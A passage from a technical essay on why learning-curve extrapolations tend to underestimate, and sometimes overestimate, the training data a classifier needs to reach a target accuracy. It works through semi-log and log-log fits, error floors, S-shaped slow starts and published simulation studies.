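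These curves clearly reached the bend, and the default choice for them was a power law with a ceiling. A logarithm was used for the slow ones. This roughly matches the algebra, because a slow curve tends to have a small exponent, and a power law with a small exponent is hard to tell from a logarithm. Silvey and Liu could often fix the ceiling at the AUC measured on the full dataset, an advantage no planner has.

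Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues made an older and better-known claim in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017). They trained networks on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images from an internal Google collection with automatically generated labels, about a fifth of which were wrong. They then trained the networks further on much smaller datasets for finding and outlining objects. They reported that performance on these tasks grew logarithmically with the number of images in the first stage.

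The evidence for a logarithm is four points plotted on a logarithmic axis, with no fitted curve or comparison with other shapes. Hestness and colleagues call the conclusion curious in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, since they found power laws in similar experiments. Viering and Loog see little reason to believe it, and add that a logarithm must eventually fail because the scores have an upper limit. The four points cover 4.9 doublings and show no levelling-off, but a power law with a small exponent could look the same.

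Sun and colleagues varied how many general images they used to pretrain the network and kept the labelled examples for the final task fixed, so their results are not a learning curve in the planner's sense either. They warned that the results probably understate the value of the data, because they had not tuned the training for such large collections. Network size also limited the gain. On one detection task, the larger collection improved a 50-layer network by 1.87 points and a 152-layer network by 3 points.

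Viering and Loog describe another study that supports the logarithm, in which Singh compared several algorithms on four datasets. Singh's fits concentrated on the first part of the curve and the comparison left out the power law with a floor, and both choices favour the logarithm.

### Why both lines overshoot

The direction of the error follows from the shape of the curve. Let x = ln n, so that a power law with a floor becomes

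A(x) = 1 - f - b e^(-cx)

The curve's slope, bc e^(-cx), is positive, so accuracy keeps rising. Its second derivative, -bc² e^(-cx), is negative, so the curve bends downwards along its whole length on semi-log axes.

A least-squares line through points on such a curve crosses it exactly twice, both times within the pilot range. The line is too high at the smallest sizes, too low in the middle and too high again at the largest. Because the curve keeps bending away from the line, the line stays too high at every larger n. Random scatter aside, the semi-log estimate of the data needed is therefore too low for any target beyond the pilot. In the worked example, the line is 1.1 points too high at 1,600 examples and 3.6 points too high at 3,500, where it predicts 90%.

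The floor f does not appear in the second derivative, so the exponent alone produces the bend. A semi-log line would therefore overshoot even if the classifier could eventually become perfect.

On log-log axes the floor is the only cause. The slope of ln E against ln n is

-c b n^(-c) / (f + b n^(-c)) = -c (1 - f/E)

With no floor, the slope is -c everywhere and the line is straight. With a floor, f/E grows as the error falls, so the slope flattens and approaches zero as the error approaches f. In the worked example, the slope is -0.30 at 100 examples, -0.275 at 400 and -0.24 at 1,600. By 16,600 examples, where the error is 10% and half of it is floor, the slope is -0.175. The log-log fit gave an exponent of 0.275, which matches the slope in the middle of the pilot, and the extrapolation used that exponent up to the target. The extended line therefore predicts too little error and too small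 a dataset, by the same two-crossings argument with error in place of accuracy.

*Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction* (2022) shows this effect in a simplified reconstruction problem where the lowest possible error is known. The error above that minimum falls approximately as a power law from 100 training examples upwards. Plotting the total error gives a smaller exponent, which the paper calls only approximate.

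In *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020) object to Sun and colleagues' claim, arguing that a log-linear relationship holds only when the floor is zero. That condition is correct for a straight line on log-log axes, but Sun and colleagues used semi-log axes, on which no power law is straight, with or without a floor.

Published log-log fits often stop before the floor matters. *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images* (2022) fits a line from 900 to 9,000 images, with an exponent of 0.62, and reports no levelling off. Researchers can also keep the line straight by enlarging the network as the data grows. Hestness and colleagues did this for machine translation and found a long straight stretch with an exponent of about 0.13. With a fixed network size, they needed a constant in the formula,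 and the exponents were 0.36 and 0.30 for the two sizes they tried. A team that plans to keep the same classifier as it adds data should therefore expect the bend.

### How much of the bend a test set can show

The bend in the worked example is in the pilot from the start. On a straight log-log line, each doubling of the training data would leave the same share of the previous error. On the true curve, the four doublings from 100 to 1,600 examples leave 81.5%, 82.2%, 83.1% and 84.0%. If the last doubling had left 81.5%, like the first, the error at 1,600 would be 15.9% instead of 16.3%, a difference of about five examples in a test set of 1,000.

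With 1,000 test examples, each accuracy in the pilot has a standard error of 1.2 to 1.5 points. The semi-log line differs from the measured accuracies by at most 1.1 points and the log-log line by at most 0.3, so both lines fit every point to within one standard error.

This comparison slightly overstates the noise in the pilot, because all five classifiers are tested on the same examples and share part of their random error. The shared part cancels when the team compares one size with another. The rest depends on how often the classifiers disagree. If only one of two classifiers is right on 100 of the 1,000 examples, the difference between their scores still has a standard error of about one percentage point.

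A standard test for curvature combines all five points. If their errors are treated as independent, the bend away from the semi-log line is about 1.5 times its standard error, and the bend away from the log-log line is about 0.3 times. Neither reaches the usual threshold of two standard errors. Detecting the log-log bend would take about 40,000 test examples. The shared test set makes the bends somewhat easier to detect than this calculation implies, but variation between training sets makes them harder to detect.

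A planner can still look at the pattern of the errors. The semi-log line is too high at the smallest and largest pilot sizes and too low at the three between them, as expected from the two-crossings argument. Holding back the last point also helped. The semi-log line fitted to the first four sizes was 2.7 points too high at the fifth, while the log-log line was off by only 0.4 points.

The shared error shifts the whole curve up or down without bending it. If the test set is one point too hard, it adds one point to the error at every training size, just as a floor one point higher would. The team cannot tell the two apart by adding training data if it keeps the same test set. Even if the team knew b and c exactly, it would put the floor at 4% and the data requirement at 9,900 with a test set one point too easy, and at 6% and 31,000 with one a point too hard.

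### Different floors, nearly the same fit

Adding a floor to the formula removes the built-in optimism of the log-log line, but the team then has to estimate the floor. A higher floor leaves less reducible error, and this smaller amount must fall faster to match the same measurements. The exponent therefore rises with the floor. The slope formula gives the exchange rate. At 400 examples the error is about 23.4% and the measured slope is about -0.275, so any pair of values with

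c (1 - f / 0.234) = 0.275

will follow the pilot closely. The table lists three such pairs with a non-zero floor, next to the two straight lines. R² is calculated on the accuracies in every row.

| Curve | Exponent | Largest miss in the pilot | R² | Estimate for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-log line | | 1.1 points | 0.98 | 3,500 |
| Log-log line (floor 0) | 0.275 | 0.3 points | 0.999 | 9,100 |
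| Floor 5% (true curve) | 0.35 | under 0.1 points | above 0.999 | 16,600 |
| Floor 8% | 0.415 | 0.3 points | 0.999 | 53,000 |
| Floor 10% | 0.478 | 0.4 points | 0.997 | never reached |

R² cannot distinguish between these curves because it measures the misses against the total variation in accuracy. Accuracy rises by almost 19 points across the pilot, so a curve can miss by half a point at every size and still account for more than 99% of the variation. Any smooth curve that rises by about the right amount will have a high R². The true curve fits best here only because the example has almost no random scatter. With a standard error of more than a point on each score, any of the last four rows could have fit best.

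The same trade-off occurs in real experiments. Hoiem and colleagues trained image classifiers on 25 to 400 images per class and fitted a power law with a floor. The average R² across 16 classifiers was 0.998. To test how stable the fit was for one network, they refitted the curve 100 times, each time drawing new error values at four training-set sizes from within the measured scatter. The fitted error at 400 images per class hardly changed and the curves extrapolated well to 1,600, but the estimated floor varied widely.

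Their published coefficients show how much this matters to a planner. For one network, with 50 layers of which they retrained only the last, they give two fits. One estimates the exponent from all the sizes, and the other fixes it at 0.5 and uses only the three largest:

E(n) = 13.5 + 56.54 n^(-0.22)

E(n) = 23.05 + 112.08 n^(-0.5)

Here E is in percent and n is the number of images per class. At 400 images per class, the errors are 28.63% and 28.65%. To reach an error of 25%, the first formula gives about 1,400 images per class and the second 3,300. To reach 20%, the first gives roughly 19,000, while the second never gets there with any amount of data. Two other fits by Hoiem and colleagues have error floors of -2.2% and -5.6%, which are impossible. For this reason, they advise against comparing floors or exponents between classifiers, and prefer to report the error at a given size and how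 quickly it is changing there.

The chest X-ray study by Nechaev and colleagues probably has the same difficulty with smaller pilots. They fitted a power law with a ceiling to results from at most 50 positive cases, then used it to estimate how many would be needed to reach an AUC of 0.90. With the most basic of their four networks, the estimate was more than a million cases, or infinity, for 16 of the 21 conditions. Some of these estimates may be reasonable, because that network never exceeded an AUC of 0.78 on any of the 16, even with all the available data. But an estimate in the millions from 50 cases mostly reflects a ceiling that could not be determined from so little data. They restricted the ceiling to between 0.8 and 1, and the estimate was infinite whenever the fitted ceiling was below 0.90.

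### What would expose the floor

More reshuffles of the pilot set would not help, since the test examples stay the same. Extra sizes between 100 and 1,600 would add little either, because the rival curves nearly coincide there. They separate at larger sizes:

| Curve | Accuracy at 3,200 | At 6,400 | At 12,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-log line | 89.4% | 94.0% | 98.7% |
| Log-log line (floor 0) | 86.7% | 89.0% | 90.9% |
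| Floor 5% (true curve) | 86.1% | 88.0% | 89.5% |
| Floor 8% | 85.6% | 87.2% | 88.4% |
| Floor 10% | 85.2% | 86.5% | 87.5% |

Doubling the training set once more, to 3,200 examples, is enough to rule out the semi-log line, which is 3.3 points too high at that size. It is much less useful for estimating the floor, because the other four predictions differ by only 1.5 points there. At 6,400 training examples the log-log line is one point above the true curve, a difference of about one standard error with 1,000 test examples. With 10,000 test examples the standard error falls to about 0.3 points, so the difference is clear.

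The team therefore needs larger training and test sets to detect the floor, and test labels cost as much as training labels. In this example, quadrupling the training set and increasing the test set tenfold would take 16,400 labels in total, nearly as many as the true data requirement. A team with 2,600 labels cannot determine the floor by measurement alone and would do better to plan for a range of floors.

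Adding results from smaller training sets needs no new data, but it may cancel the curvature a team is looking for. In theory these results would help. At 25 examples the true formula gives an error of 53.6% and the log-log line gives 50.7%, a wider gap than at any of the larger sizes in the table. However, the formula is least reliable at such small sizes. With two equally common classes, guessing gives an error of 50%, so a real curve would be below both predictions. Hoiem and colleagues found that results from fewer than 25 images per class departed from their formula. With so few examples, error often falls slowly at first, which bends the log-log plot in the opposite direction from the bend caused by the error floor.

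## How large are the underestimates?

The size of the underestimate depends mainly on how close the target is to the highest reachable accuracy. The learning curve has a slope of c (1 - f - A) / n, so the sensitivity formula applied earlier to the fits by Figueroa and colleagues can be restated for a small accuracy error, dA:

dn/n = dA / [c (1 - f - A)]

The term 1 - f - A is the distance from the target to the ceiling, and halving it doubles the effect of a given accuracy error. In the worked example, c is 0.35 and the ceiling is 95%. At a target of 90%, one percentage point of accuracy corresponds to 0.01 / (0.35 × 0.05), or about 57% more data, compared with 19% at a target of 80%.

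The formula is only approximate when the error is a sizeable part of the distance to the ceiling. If a fitted curve is too high by δ at the size it recommends, the exact estimate ratio is

(1 + δ / (1 - f - A*))^(-1/c)

The earlier estimates correspond to ratios of 0.59 for the test set that is one point too easy and 1.89 for the one that is one point too hard. The log-log line is 1.2 points too high at the amount of training data it predicts, which is enough to produce its ratio of 0.55.

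### Targets near the ceiling

The same two lines, fitted to the same five pilot results, give these estimates for other targets:

| Target accuracy | True data requirement | Semi-log estimate | Semi-log ratio | Log-log estimate | Log-log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 2,300 | 1,700 | 0.72 | 2,100 | 0.91 |
| 90% | 16,600 | 3,500 | 0.21 | 9,100 | 0.55 |
| 94% | 1,650,000 | 6,400 | 0.004 | 58,000 | 0.035 |
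| 96% | unreachable | 8,600 | | 254,000 | |

For a target of 85%, just above the pilot's best score of 83.7%, the log-log estimate is good enough for most planning. Raising the target from 90% to 94% multiplies the true requirement by about 100, the log-log estimate by 6.4 and the semi-log estimate by 1.8. At 94%, the semi-log estimate is too low by a factor of about 260. A team that collected the amount of data in the semi-log estimate for 94% would reach 88.0%, and a team that used the log-log estimate would reach 91.8%.

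The log-log line predicts that 254,000 examples would be enough to reach 96%, but that target is unreachable, and the team would need more than 254,000 even for 94%. A log-linear fit has no typical ratio of estimated to required examples, because the ratio falls towards zero as the target approaches the ceiling.

### A simulation on seven vision tasks

In 2022, Mahmood and colleagues measured the error in estimated data requirements for real neural networks. They took fully labeled datasets, fitted learning curves using only a small part of each, and checked how much data the curves predicted would be needed.

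Three of their seven tasks were image classification, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (50,000 small pictures each, in 10 and 100 classes) and ImageNet (1.28 million photographs). Two were object detection, on VOC (everyday photographs) and nuScenes (driving scenes). The other two were segmentation, which means labelling regions of a scene. One used street images from BDD100K, and the other used nuScenes to map the road as seen from above. Detection and segmentation have their own scores out of 100, so only the three classification tasks have a learning curve for accuracy.

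The pilot was 10% of each dataset, except for VOC, where it was 20%. They drew nested subsets of evenly increasing size from the pilot. For CIFAR-100 these were 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of the full dataset, a range of only 2.3 doublings. They trained a network on each subset and fitted four functions to the scores by least squares, giving each point twice the weight of the one before. With five points, the largest subset gets just over half of the total weight.

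Each function has three adjustable numbers, written here as r, s and t:

| Function | Predicted score, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Power law | r n^s + t |
| Logarithmic | r log(n + s) + t |
| Algebraic root | 100n / (1 + \|r n\|^s)^(1/s) + t |
| Arctan | (200/π) arctan(r (π/2) n + s) + t |

The logarithmic function is the semi-log line with a shift s, which matters little once n is much larger than s. The four functions do not include the log-log fit, in which error falls towards zero. The one called a "power law" is a different curve.

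To find the true requirement, they trained networks on larger subsets, usually in steps of 10% up to the full dataset, and joined the measured scores with straight lines. They then solved each fitted function for the dataset size n needed to reach a target score, and compared it with the size at which the joined line reached that target. They repeated this for a range of targets and for one, three or five collection rounds. The one-round simulation tests the method as most planners would use it, estimating once and buying data once.

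These are the lowest one-round estimate ratios over all the targets:

| Task | Power law | Logarithmic | Algebraic root | Arctan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, classification | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 1.13 |
| ImageNet, classification | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 1.02 |
| VOC, detection | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| nuScenes, detection | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| BDD100K, segmentation | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
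| nuScenes, segmentation | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

CIFAR-10 is missing because Mahmood and colleagues used it to tune a correction for the other datasets. On every task except VOC, the first three functions gave estimates that were too low. Their lowest estimates for each task were between a third and four-fifths of the data needed, and their average estimates were higher.

The ratios also understate the shortfall for a team buying data, because they include the pilot data it already has. Suppose a team has a pilot set of 125,000 ImageNet images and needs 900,000 in total to reach its target. With a ratio of 0.43, it would estimate a total of 387,000 and buy 262,000 new images, about a third of the 775,000 it needs to add.

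Even so, the logarithmic fits did better than the semi-log line in the worked example, which had a ratio of 0.21 for a similar tenfold extrapolation. This is probably partly because the weighting brings the fitted slope close to the slope at the end of the pilot. In the example, the average slope was 4.6 points per doubling, but the last doubling added only 3.1. Extending the line from the last point at this lower slope gives about 6,500 examples, a ratio of 0.39.

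The design also left out the hardest cases, because the true requirement could be known only for targets that the full dataset could reach. It therefore didn't test impossible targets or extrapolations beyond about tenfold. The nuScenes detection results are less reliable than the others, because training took so much computation that the pilot curve had only two points. Infinitely many curves with three adjustable numbers pass through two points, so the fitted curve depends on where the fitting program starts.

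In their 2025 extension of this work, Mahmood and colleagues counted how often a single purchase of data, sized using a power-law fit, was too small to reach the target score. The targets ranged from one point above the pilot's score to the score of the full dataset. The purchase was too small for all of the targets on CIFAR-10, 99% on ImageNet, 95% on nuScenes segmentation, 77% on BDD100K and 56% on CIFAR-100.

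The method also fell short for 36% of the VOC targets, although the lowest VOC ratio in 2022 was above 1. When it reached a VOC target, it collected on average more than twice as many new images as necessary. It therefore seems to err in both directions on VOC. This may be because the measured VOC curve does not always rise or flatten smoothly, as the earlier study noted.

Estimates are even less reliable when the target is a score for a single class rather than the average over all classes. Mahmood and colleagues fitted separate curves for each type of object in nuScenes, such as bicycles and trucks, starting from 2,813 images. All four functions, including arctan, tended to predict too high a score for most types. For bicycles, trucks and construction vehicles, the measured score sometimes fell as the training set grew.

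### Why the free offset did not help

The power law in this simulation has an adjustable offset, t, which resembles the floor that the log-log fit lacks. Whether the offset can remove the bias towards underestimating the data needed depends on the sign of the exponent.

If r and s are both negative, r n^s shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the score rises towards a ceiling at the offset t, and the formula is the power law with a floor. If r and s are both positive, t is the score at n = 0, and the score given by the formula grows without limit as n increases.

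The supplement to the 2022 paper describes the power law and the logarithm as "unbounded", which matches the positive case. The 2025 extension restricts s to between 0 and 0.999, which rules out a ceiling.

With a positive exponent, the fitted curve bends upwards on semi-log axes, while the true curve, a power law with a floor, bends downwards. If x = ln n, the second derivative of r e^(sx) + t is r s² e^(sx), which is positive. The closest the fitted curve can come to the true shape is a straight semi-log line, which it approaches as s goes to zero and t goes to minus infinity.

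The 2025 settings do not allow t below -10, so the fit cannot get that close. For the worked example, an unweighted fit within those limits gives an estimate of about 3,100 examples for 90% accuracy, slightly fewer than the semi-log line's 3,500 and far below the true 16,600. This agrees with the simulation, where the power law's lowest ratio was below the logarithm's on every task.

The curve can also predict scores far outside the possible range. When Mahmood and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100 test with a 50-layer network and a 10% pilot, the power law's predictions for larger datasets missed by an average of 276 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The three runs behind that average differed enormously, and in at least one of them the predictions must have been far above 100%.

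Allowing a negative exponent would make a ceiling possible, but the team would still have to estimate its height from the pilot. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) illustrates the difficulty by repeating the same fit on independent samples of 128 language-model training runs. The models had 4 to 34 million parameters, and the curves described performance against model size, not the number of training examples. The fits agreed well near the data, but their estimates of the floor varied wildly. The paper concludes that such estimates are unreliable until the curve begins to level off, but a planner with a small pilot usually has to decide before then.

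### The best predictor of accuracy can be a poor estimator of data

Mahmood and colleagues also measured how well each function predicted the score itself, using the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) over all the larger subsets. On ImageNet, with a 10% pilot, arctan had the lowest error at 3.2 points, compared with 17.2 for the logarithm, 23.9 for the power law and 60.1 for the algebraic root.

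They then used the same fits to plan for 67% accuracy, which requires about 900,000 images. The arctan estimate was about 4.5 million, five times too many and more than three times the size of ImageNet. They say the other three functions came close to the right amount, though this agrees better with their five-round results than with the one-round ratios in the table above.

An arctan curve approaches its ceiling quickly, with the remaining distance shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of images. Suppose the curve predicts 63.8% at 900,000 images, which is 3.2 points too low, and levels off at 67.8%. To reach 67%, the remaining distance must shrink from 4 points to 0.8, which takes five times as many images, or 4.5 million. These numbers are illustrative because the fitted coefficients are not published, but they show that an error of about 3 points can produce an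 estimate this large. If the ceiling were one point lower, the curve would never reach 67% and the estimate would be infinite.

An optimistic curve crosses the target too early, often not far beyond the pilot, where it has had little room to diverge from the true curve. Most of the power law's 24-point error comes from larger sizes, which have no effect on the estimate. The estimate also cannot be smaller than the pilot, because the team already has that data. With a pilot of 125,000 images and 900,000 needed, the ratio of the estimate to the true requirement cannot fall below 0.14, but it has no upper limit.

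The average miss also doesn't show the direction of the error. Across 21 combinations of task and pilot size, arctan was one of the two most pessimistic functions in 19, the algebraic root in 13, the logarithm in 7 and the power law in none. When Mahmood and colleagues switched to a measure that keeps the sign of the error and favours small overestimates of the score, arctan no longer had a clear lead. It came first or tied for first in 7 of the 21 cases, compared with 8 for the algebraic root, 7 for the logarithm and 4 for the power law.

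A larger pilot reduces the errors in predicted accuracy, but the errors in dataset size can remain considerable. With a pilot of 600,000 ImageNet images, the four functions predicted accuracy at 900,000 images with errors of 1% to 6%, but their estimates of the data needed for 67% accuracy were wrong by 120,000 to 310,000 images. The 2025 extension gives a more extreme example, in which two curves both had an accuracy error of less than 6% at 900,000 images. The curve that overestimated accuracy gave an estimate of 580,000 images, and the one that underestimated it gave 3 million.

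The extension also raises some doubt about which functions overestimate and which underestimate. In its one-round ImageNet test, the logarithm's estimates were high enough to meet every target but led to collecting about 25 times as many new images as necessary, while arctan's estimates were too low for every target. This is the reverse of the 2022 result, and the paper does not explain the difference. The cause may be a labelling mistake or changes in the fitting program, such as the limits on the coefficients. The power law's estimates were too low in both studies, so the evidence about it is firmer.

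### What recent studies measure

For the 2022 ratios, Mahmood and colleagues classified images with ResNets, a 2015 design, and trained the BDD100K network from random starting weights. A team in 2026 would more often start from a large pretrained model, which can reach a useful score with far fewer labels. The algebra still applies, but the exponent and ceiling will differ, so a planner should not treat 0.43 or 0.47 as a constant.

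Few newer studies measure the error in the estimated data requirement. Shamsutdinova and colleagues reviewed sample-size methods for clinical models in 2026 and wrote that extrapolation "shows variable accuracy", citing the 2012 study by Figueroa and colleagues, which measured errors in predicted accuracy. Kruzel and Klein also judge their fits by the error in accuracy.

Nechaev and colleagues do the same with AUC for chest X-rays. They report that the average error in predicted AUC falls quickly until the pilot has about 50 to 100 positive cases. Their results table still allows a rough check of the data requirement, because it lists both the estimated number of cases for an AUC of 0.90 and the AUC measured on all the available data. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the fit for one pretrained network gave 67 cases, but the network reached only 0.81 on the full data. For a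 calcified aorta, the fits for two networks gave 97 and 338 cases, and the networks reached 0.89 and 0.88. Nechaev and colleagues trained on up to 1,000 positive cases but do not list the number for each condition. If they had more cases than the estimates, as seems likely for such common findings, all three estimates were too low.

*How Many Labels Are Enough?* comes closer to the planner's question because it extrapolates the number of labels needed to reach a target and compares the result with a fit to the full curve. But it is meant to help choose between active learning methods, so it mainly checks whether the pilot identifies the method that needs the fewest labels. On two of its medical image collections, pilots of 20% or more did so. A pilot can pass this test even if every estimated label count is wrong, provided the same method still has the lowest count. The reference count also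 comes from a fitted curve rather than a direct measurement of when the classifier reached the target.

*Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) also solves fitted curves for n, but without the data to check the answers. It fits power laws with a floor to standard tabular datasets and estimates how many rows are needed for an AUC of 0.85. The estimate is below 400 for the easiest problems and 2.8 billion for a linear model on a dataset of German credit applicants, which the paper says should be read as unattainable. The fitted exponent in that case is 0.038, so 1/c is about 26, and a 10% change in the coefficient b would multiply or divide the estimate by about 12. The paper marks every estimate that requires more than a tenfold extrapolation.

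*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) takes a more cautious approach to classifiers trained on examples labelled by a large language model. For each task, it estimates how many times larger the training set would have to be to gain one or two points of accuracy, then refits the curve to resampled data to get an interval. The intervals are wide and often have no upper limit, which means the curve may already have flattened. Each task has only 42 to 346 test examples. Even with 346, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 2 points, as large as the gain the planner wants to predict.

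Mitsakakis, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared estimated sample sizes with true ones in *Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data*, though without fitting a pilot curve. They drew 2,300 samples of different sizes from each of 13 datasets, which had between about 250,000 and 4.7 million usable records, and trained three kinds of model built from many decision trees. They defined the true requirement as the sample size at which a given share of models, such as 90%, reached a set fraction of the AUC available from the full data. Their calculator estimates this size from general features of a dataset, such as the number of variables and the balance between the two classes. They tested it on each dataset after building it from the other 12.

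The abstract reports a median error of 25% for one of the three methods, with a target of 85% of the best AUC and 90% certainty. That median understates the typical size of the errors because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. The middle half of the errors ranged from 61% too few records to 255% too many. On a measure that treats both directions alike, the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of about 3.4.

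At 80% certainty, the calculator estimated 444 records for a hospital dataset that needed 1,410, and 855 for a health survey that needed 100. The target was also undemanding, since 85% of a full-data AUC of 0.80 is only 0.68. The calculator is meant for use before any data exist, so these results cannot show whether a pilot curve would have given better estimates for the same datasets.

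## When does the fit ask for too much data instead?

The underestimates come from curves that flatten as the training set grows, but many curves also rise slowly at first. A line fitted to that slow part is too shallow and reaches the target accuracy at too large a training set size, so the estimate ratio is above 1.

### A slow start makes an S

The power law with a floor cannot describe a slow start, because its error shoots up as n approaches zero. Adding a constant m to n removes the problem:

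A(n) = 1 - f - b (n + m)^(-c)

Accuracy now starts at 1 - f - b m^(-c), which can equal the accuracy of guessing. Once n is much larger than m, m hardly matters and the curve is nearly the same as the usual one.

To see the shape on a semi-log plot, let x = ln n and differentiate twice:

dA/dx = bc n (n + m)^(-c-1)

d²A/dx² = bc n (n + m)^(-c-2) (m - cn)

The last bracket decides the sign. The curve bends upwards until n = m/c and downwards after that, which makes an S.

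The S shape comes from the logarithmic axis. On linear axes the slope is bc (n + m)^(-c-1), which falls from the first example onwards, so each new example helps less than the one before. But early doublings gain little because they add few examples. Doubling from 25 to 50 adds only 25, while doubling from 400 to 800 adds 400.

Suppose a classifier has 20 equally common classes, so guessing is right 5% of the time, and its curve has f = 0.05, b = 18, c = 0.5 and m = 400. The semi-log turning point is 400 / 0.5 = 800 examples.

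| Training examples | Accuracy | Gain over the row above | Error as a share of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7.7% | | |
| 50 | 10.1% | 2.5 points | 97% |
| 100 | 14.5% | 4.4 points | 95% |
| 200 | 21.5% | 7.0 points | 92% |
| 400 | 31.4% | 9.8 points | 87% |
| 800 | 43.0% | 11.7 points | 83% |
| 1,600 | 54.8% | 11.7 points | 79% |
| 3,200 | 65.0% | 10.2 points | 77.3% |
| 6,400 | 73.2% | 8.2 points | 76.7% |
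| 12,800 | 79.3% | 6.2 points | 77.0% |
| 25,600 | 83.8% | 4.5 points | 78.2% |

The log-log plot has a turning point too, but a later one. Differentiating ln E twice puts it at

n = (m/c) (E/f)

where E is the error at that size. E is always larger than f, so the log-log curve keeps steepening after the semi-log curve has begun to flatten. Here it turns at about 4,800 examples, six times later. With no floor it never turns, and a log-log line is too shallow wherever the team fits it.

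A target of 85% needs 32,000 examples. These are the estimates from four pilots, each with five sizes that double:

| Pilot sizes | Semi-log estimate | Ratio | Log-log estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 400 | 305,000 | 9.5 | 1.1 billion | 35,000 |
| 100 to 1,600 | 13,700 | 0.43 | 241,000 | 7.5 |
| 400 to 6,400 | 12,700 | 0.40 | 37,600 | 1.2 |
| 1,600 to 25,600 | 23,900 | 0.75 | 30,800 | 0.96 |

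The same classifier and target produce errors in both directions, and the second pilot produces both at once.

Whether the fit overestimates also depends on the target. A semi-log line rises without limit, so even one fitted to the slow early part of the learning curve eventually crosses above the curve. The line from the first pilot overestimates the data needed for targets up to about 93% and underestimates it for higher targets. For a 94% target, it predicts 880,000 examples, but the true requirement is 3.2 million.

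A slow start can have several causes. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, models learning as the gradual mastery of separate situations. If the chance of mastering a new situation grows with the number already mastered, the result is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped even on linear axes. Right-or-wrong scoring, such as accuracy, can also produce an S-shaped curve from steady progress, because an answer that gets closer to correct still scores zero until it is correct. Novikov warns that different mechanisms produce curves of the same shape, so a team cannot identify the cause from the curve.

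### Five examples per class

In *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in image recognition. They took networks pretrained on large image collections and trained them further on 16 classification and 10 object detection datasets. Most of the classification fits used each size from one to five images per class. Three datasets with few classes needed up to 25 or 30 images per class, and the detection fits used up to 20.

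On log-log axes they saw error fall slowly at first, then faster, then along a straight line. Their piecewise power law follows this pattern with a quadratic up to a switching point N and a straight line beyond it:

log E(n) = t₁ + t₂ log n + t₃ (log n)² for n up to N

log E(n) = t₄ + t₅ log n for larger n

The two pieces must meet at N with the same slope, which fixes t₅ = t₂ + 2t₃ log N and t₄ = t₁ - t₃ (log N)². That leaves four numbers to estimate, and five noisy points don't determine N well. Jain and colleagues therefore predict N from the five pilot results and the number of classes, using a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) trained on the complete learning curves of other datasets. Most of its predictions were within a factor of three of the best value.

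Across the classification datasets, the piecewise law's average error in predicted accuracy was 5.8 points, compared with 9.2 for a power law with a floor. For detection, the average errors were 2.4 and 3.6 points, respectively. The power law did better on four classification datasets (CUB200 birds, DTD textures, one of two flower collections and, barely, MIT-67 indoor scenes) and on one detection dataset, VisDrone. With a larger pilot of 30% of each dataset, the power law's average error fell to 3.2 points and the piecewise law's to 1.6.

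Jain and colleagues also limit how far each collection round may extrapolate, because a better curve alone did not fix the data estimates. They calculate the standard error of the predicted accuracy, which grows with distance from the measured points. A round stops at the predicted requirement or at the size where three standard errors reach five percentage points, whichever is smaller. They then retrain the classifier, refit the curve and continue, for at most five rounds. In their main illustration, the power law overestimates the data needed by a factor of 12. The piecewise law reduces that factor to 1.9 in one round, and to 1.2 in two rounds with the limit.

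The limit works because a team can buy more data in a later round but can't recover money it spent on too much data in the first. Without a limit, allowing five rounds left the power law's large overestimates unchanged.

These are average estimate ratios for some of the classification datasets. The target was the accuracy reached with 90% of the full dataset.

| Dataset | Power law, one round | Piecewise, one round | Piecewise, up to five limited rounds |
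|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Caltech256, objects | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| iCassava, leaf diseases | 2.7 | 90 | 1.5 |
| Stanford Cars | 9.4 | 16.5 | 1.2 |
| UCF101, human actions | 20 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 40 | 71 | 2.0 |
| EuroSAT, satellite images | over 1,000 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Over all 16 classification datasets, the one-round power law overestimated the data needed on 11, underestimated it on four and was about right on one. For cars, aircraft and leaf diseases, the piecewise law alone was worse than the power law, and the improvement came from the limit. Jain and colleagues applied the limit only to the piecewise law, so we can't tell from their comparison how well a plain power law would do with it. Their headline reductions in data error, 76% for classification and 91% for detection, leave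 out the datasets where the power law overestimated by a factor of ten or more.

The slow start does not explain every overestimate in the table. On EuroSAT and CIFAR-10, the piecewise law predicted accuracy exactly as well as a plain log-log line, which suggests that the pilot curves were already nearly straight. The power law probably failed there because five scattered points could not determine its floor, as with the infinite estimates for chest X-rays. On EuroSAT, the log-log line probably underestimated the requirement, since the piecewise estimate was only 0.3 times the true value.

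The piecewise law has no floor, so it corrects for the early bend in the learning curve but not for the later levelling-off. Six of its 16 one-round estimates were too low. Jain and colleagues report seeing no levelling-off in their datasets and leave modelling it to later work.

### Fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on examples of a particular task. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, fine-tuned 30 language models of 100 million to 7 billion parameters for translation, summarisation and following instructions. The training sets doubled repeatedly in size, from 200 to 1,638,400 examples. They measured test loss, which is low when a model gives high probability to the correct words.

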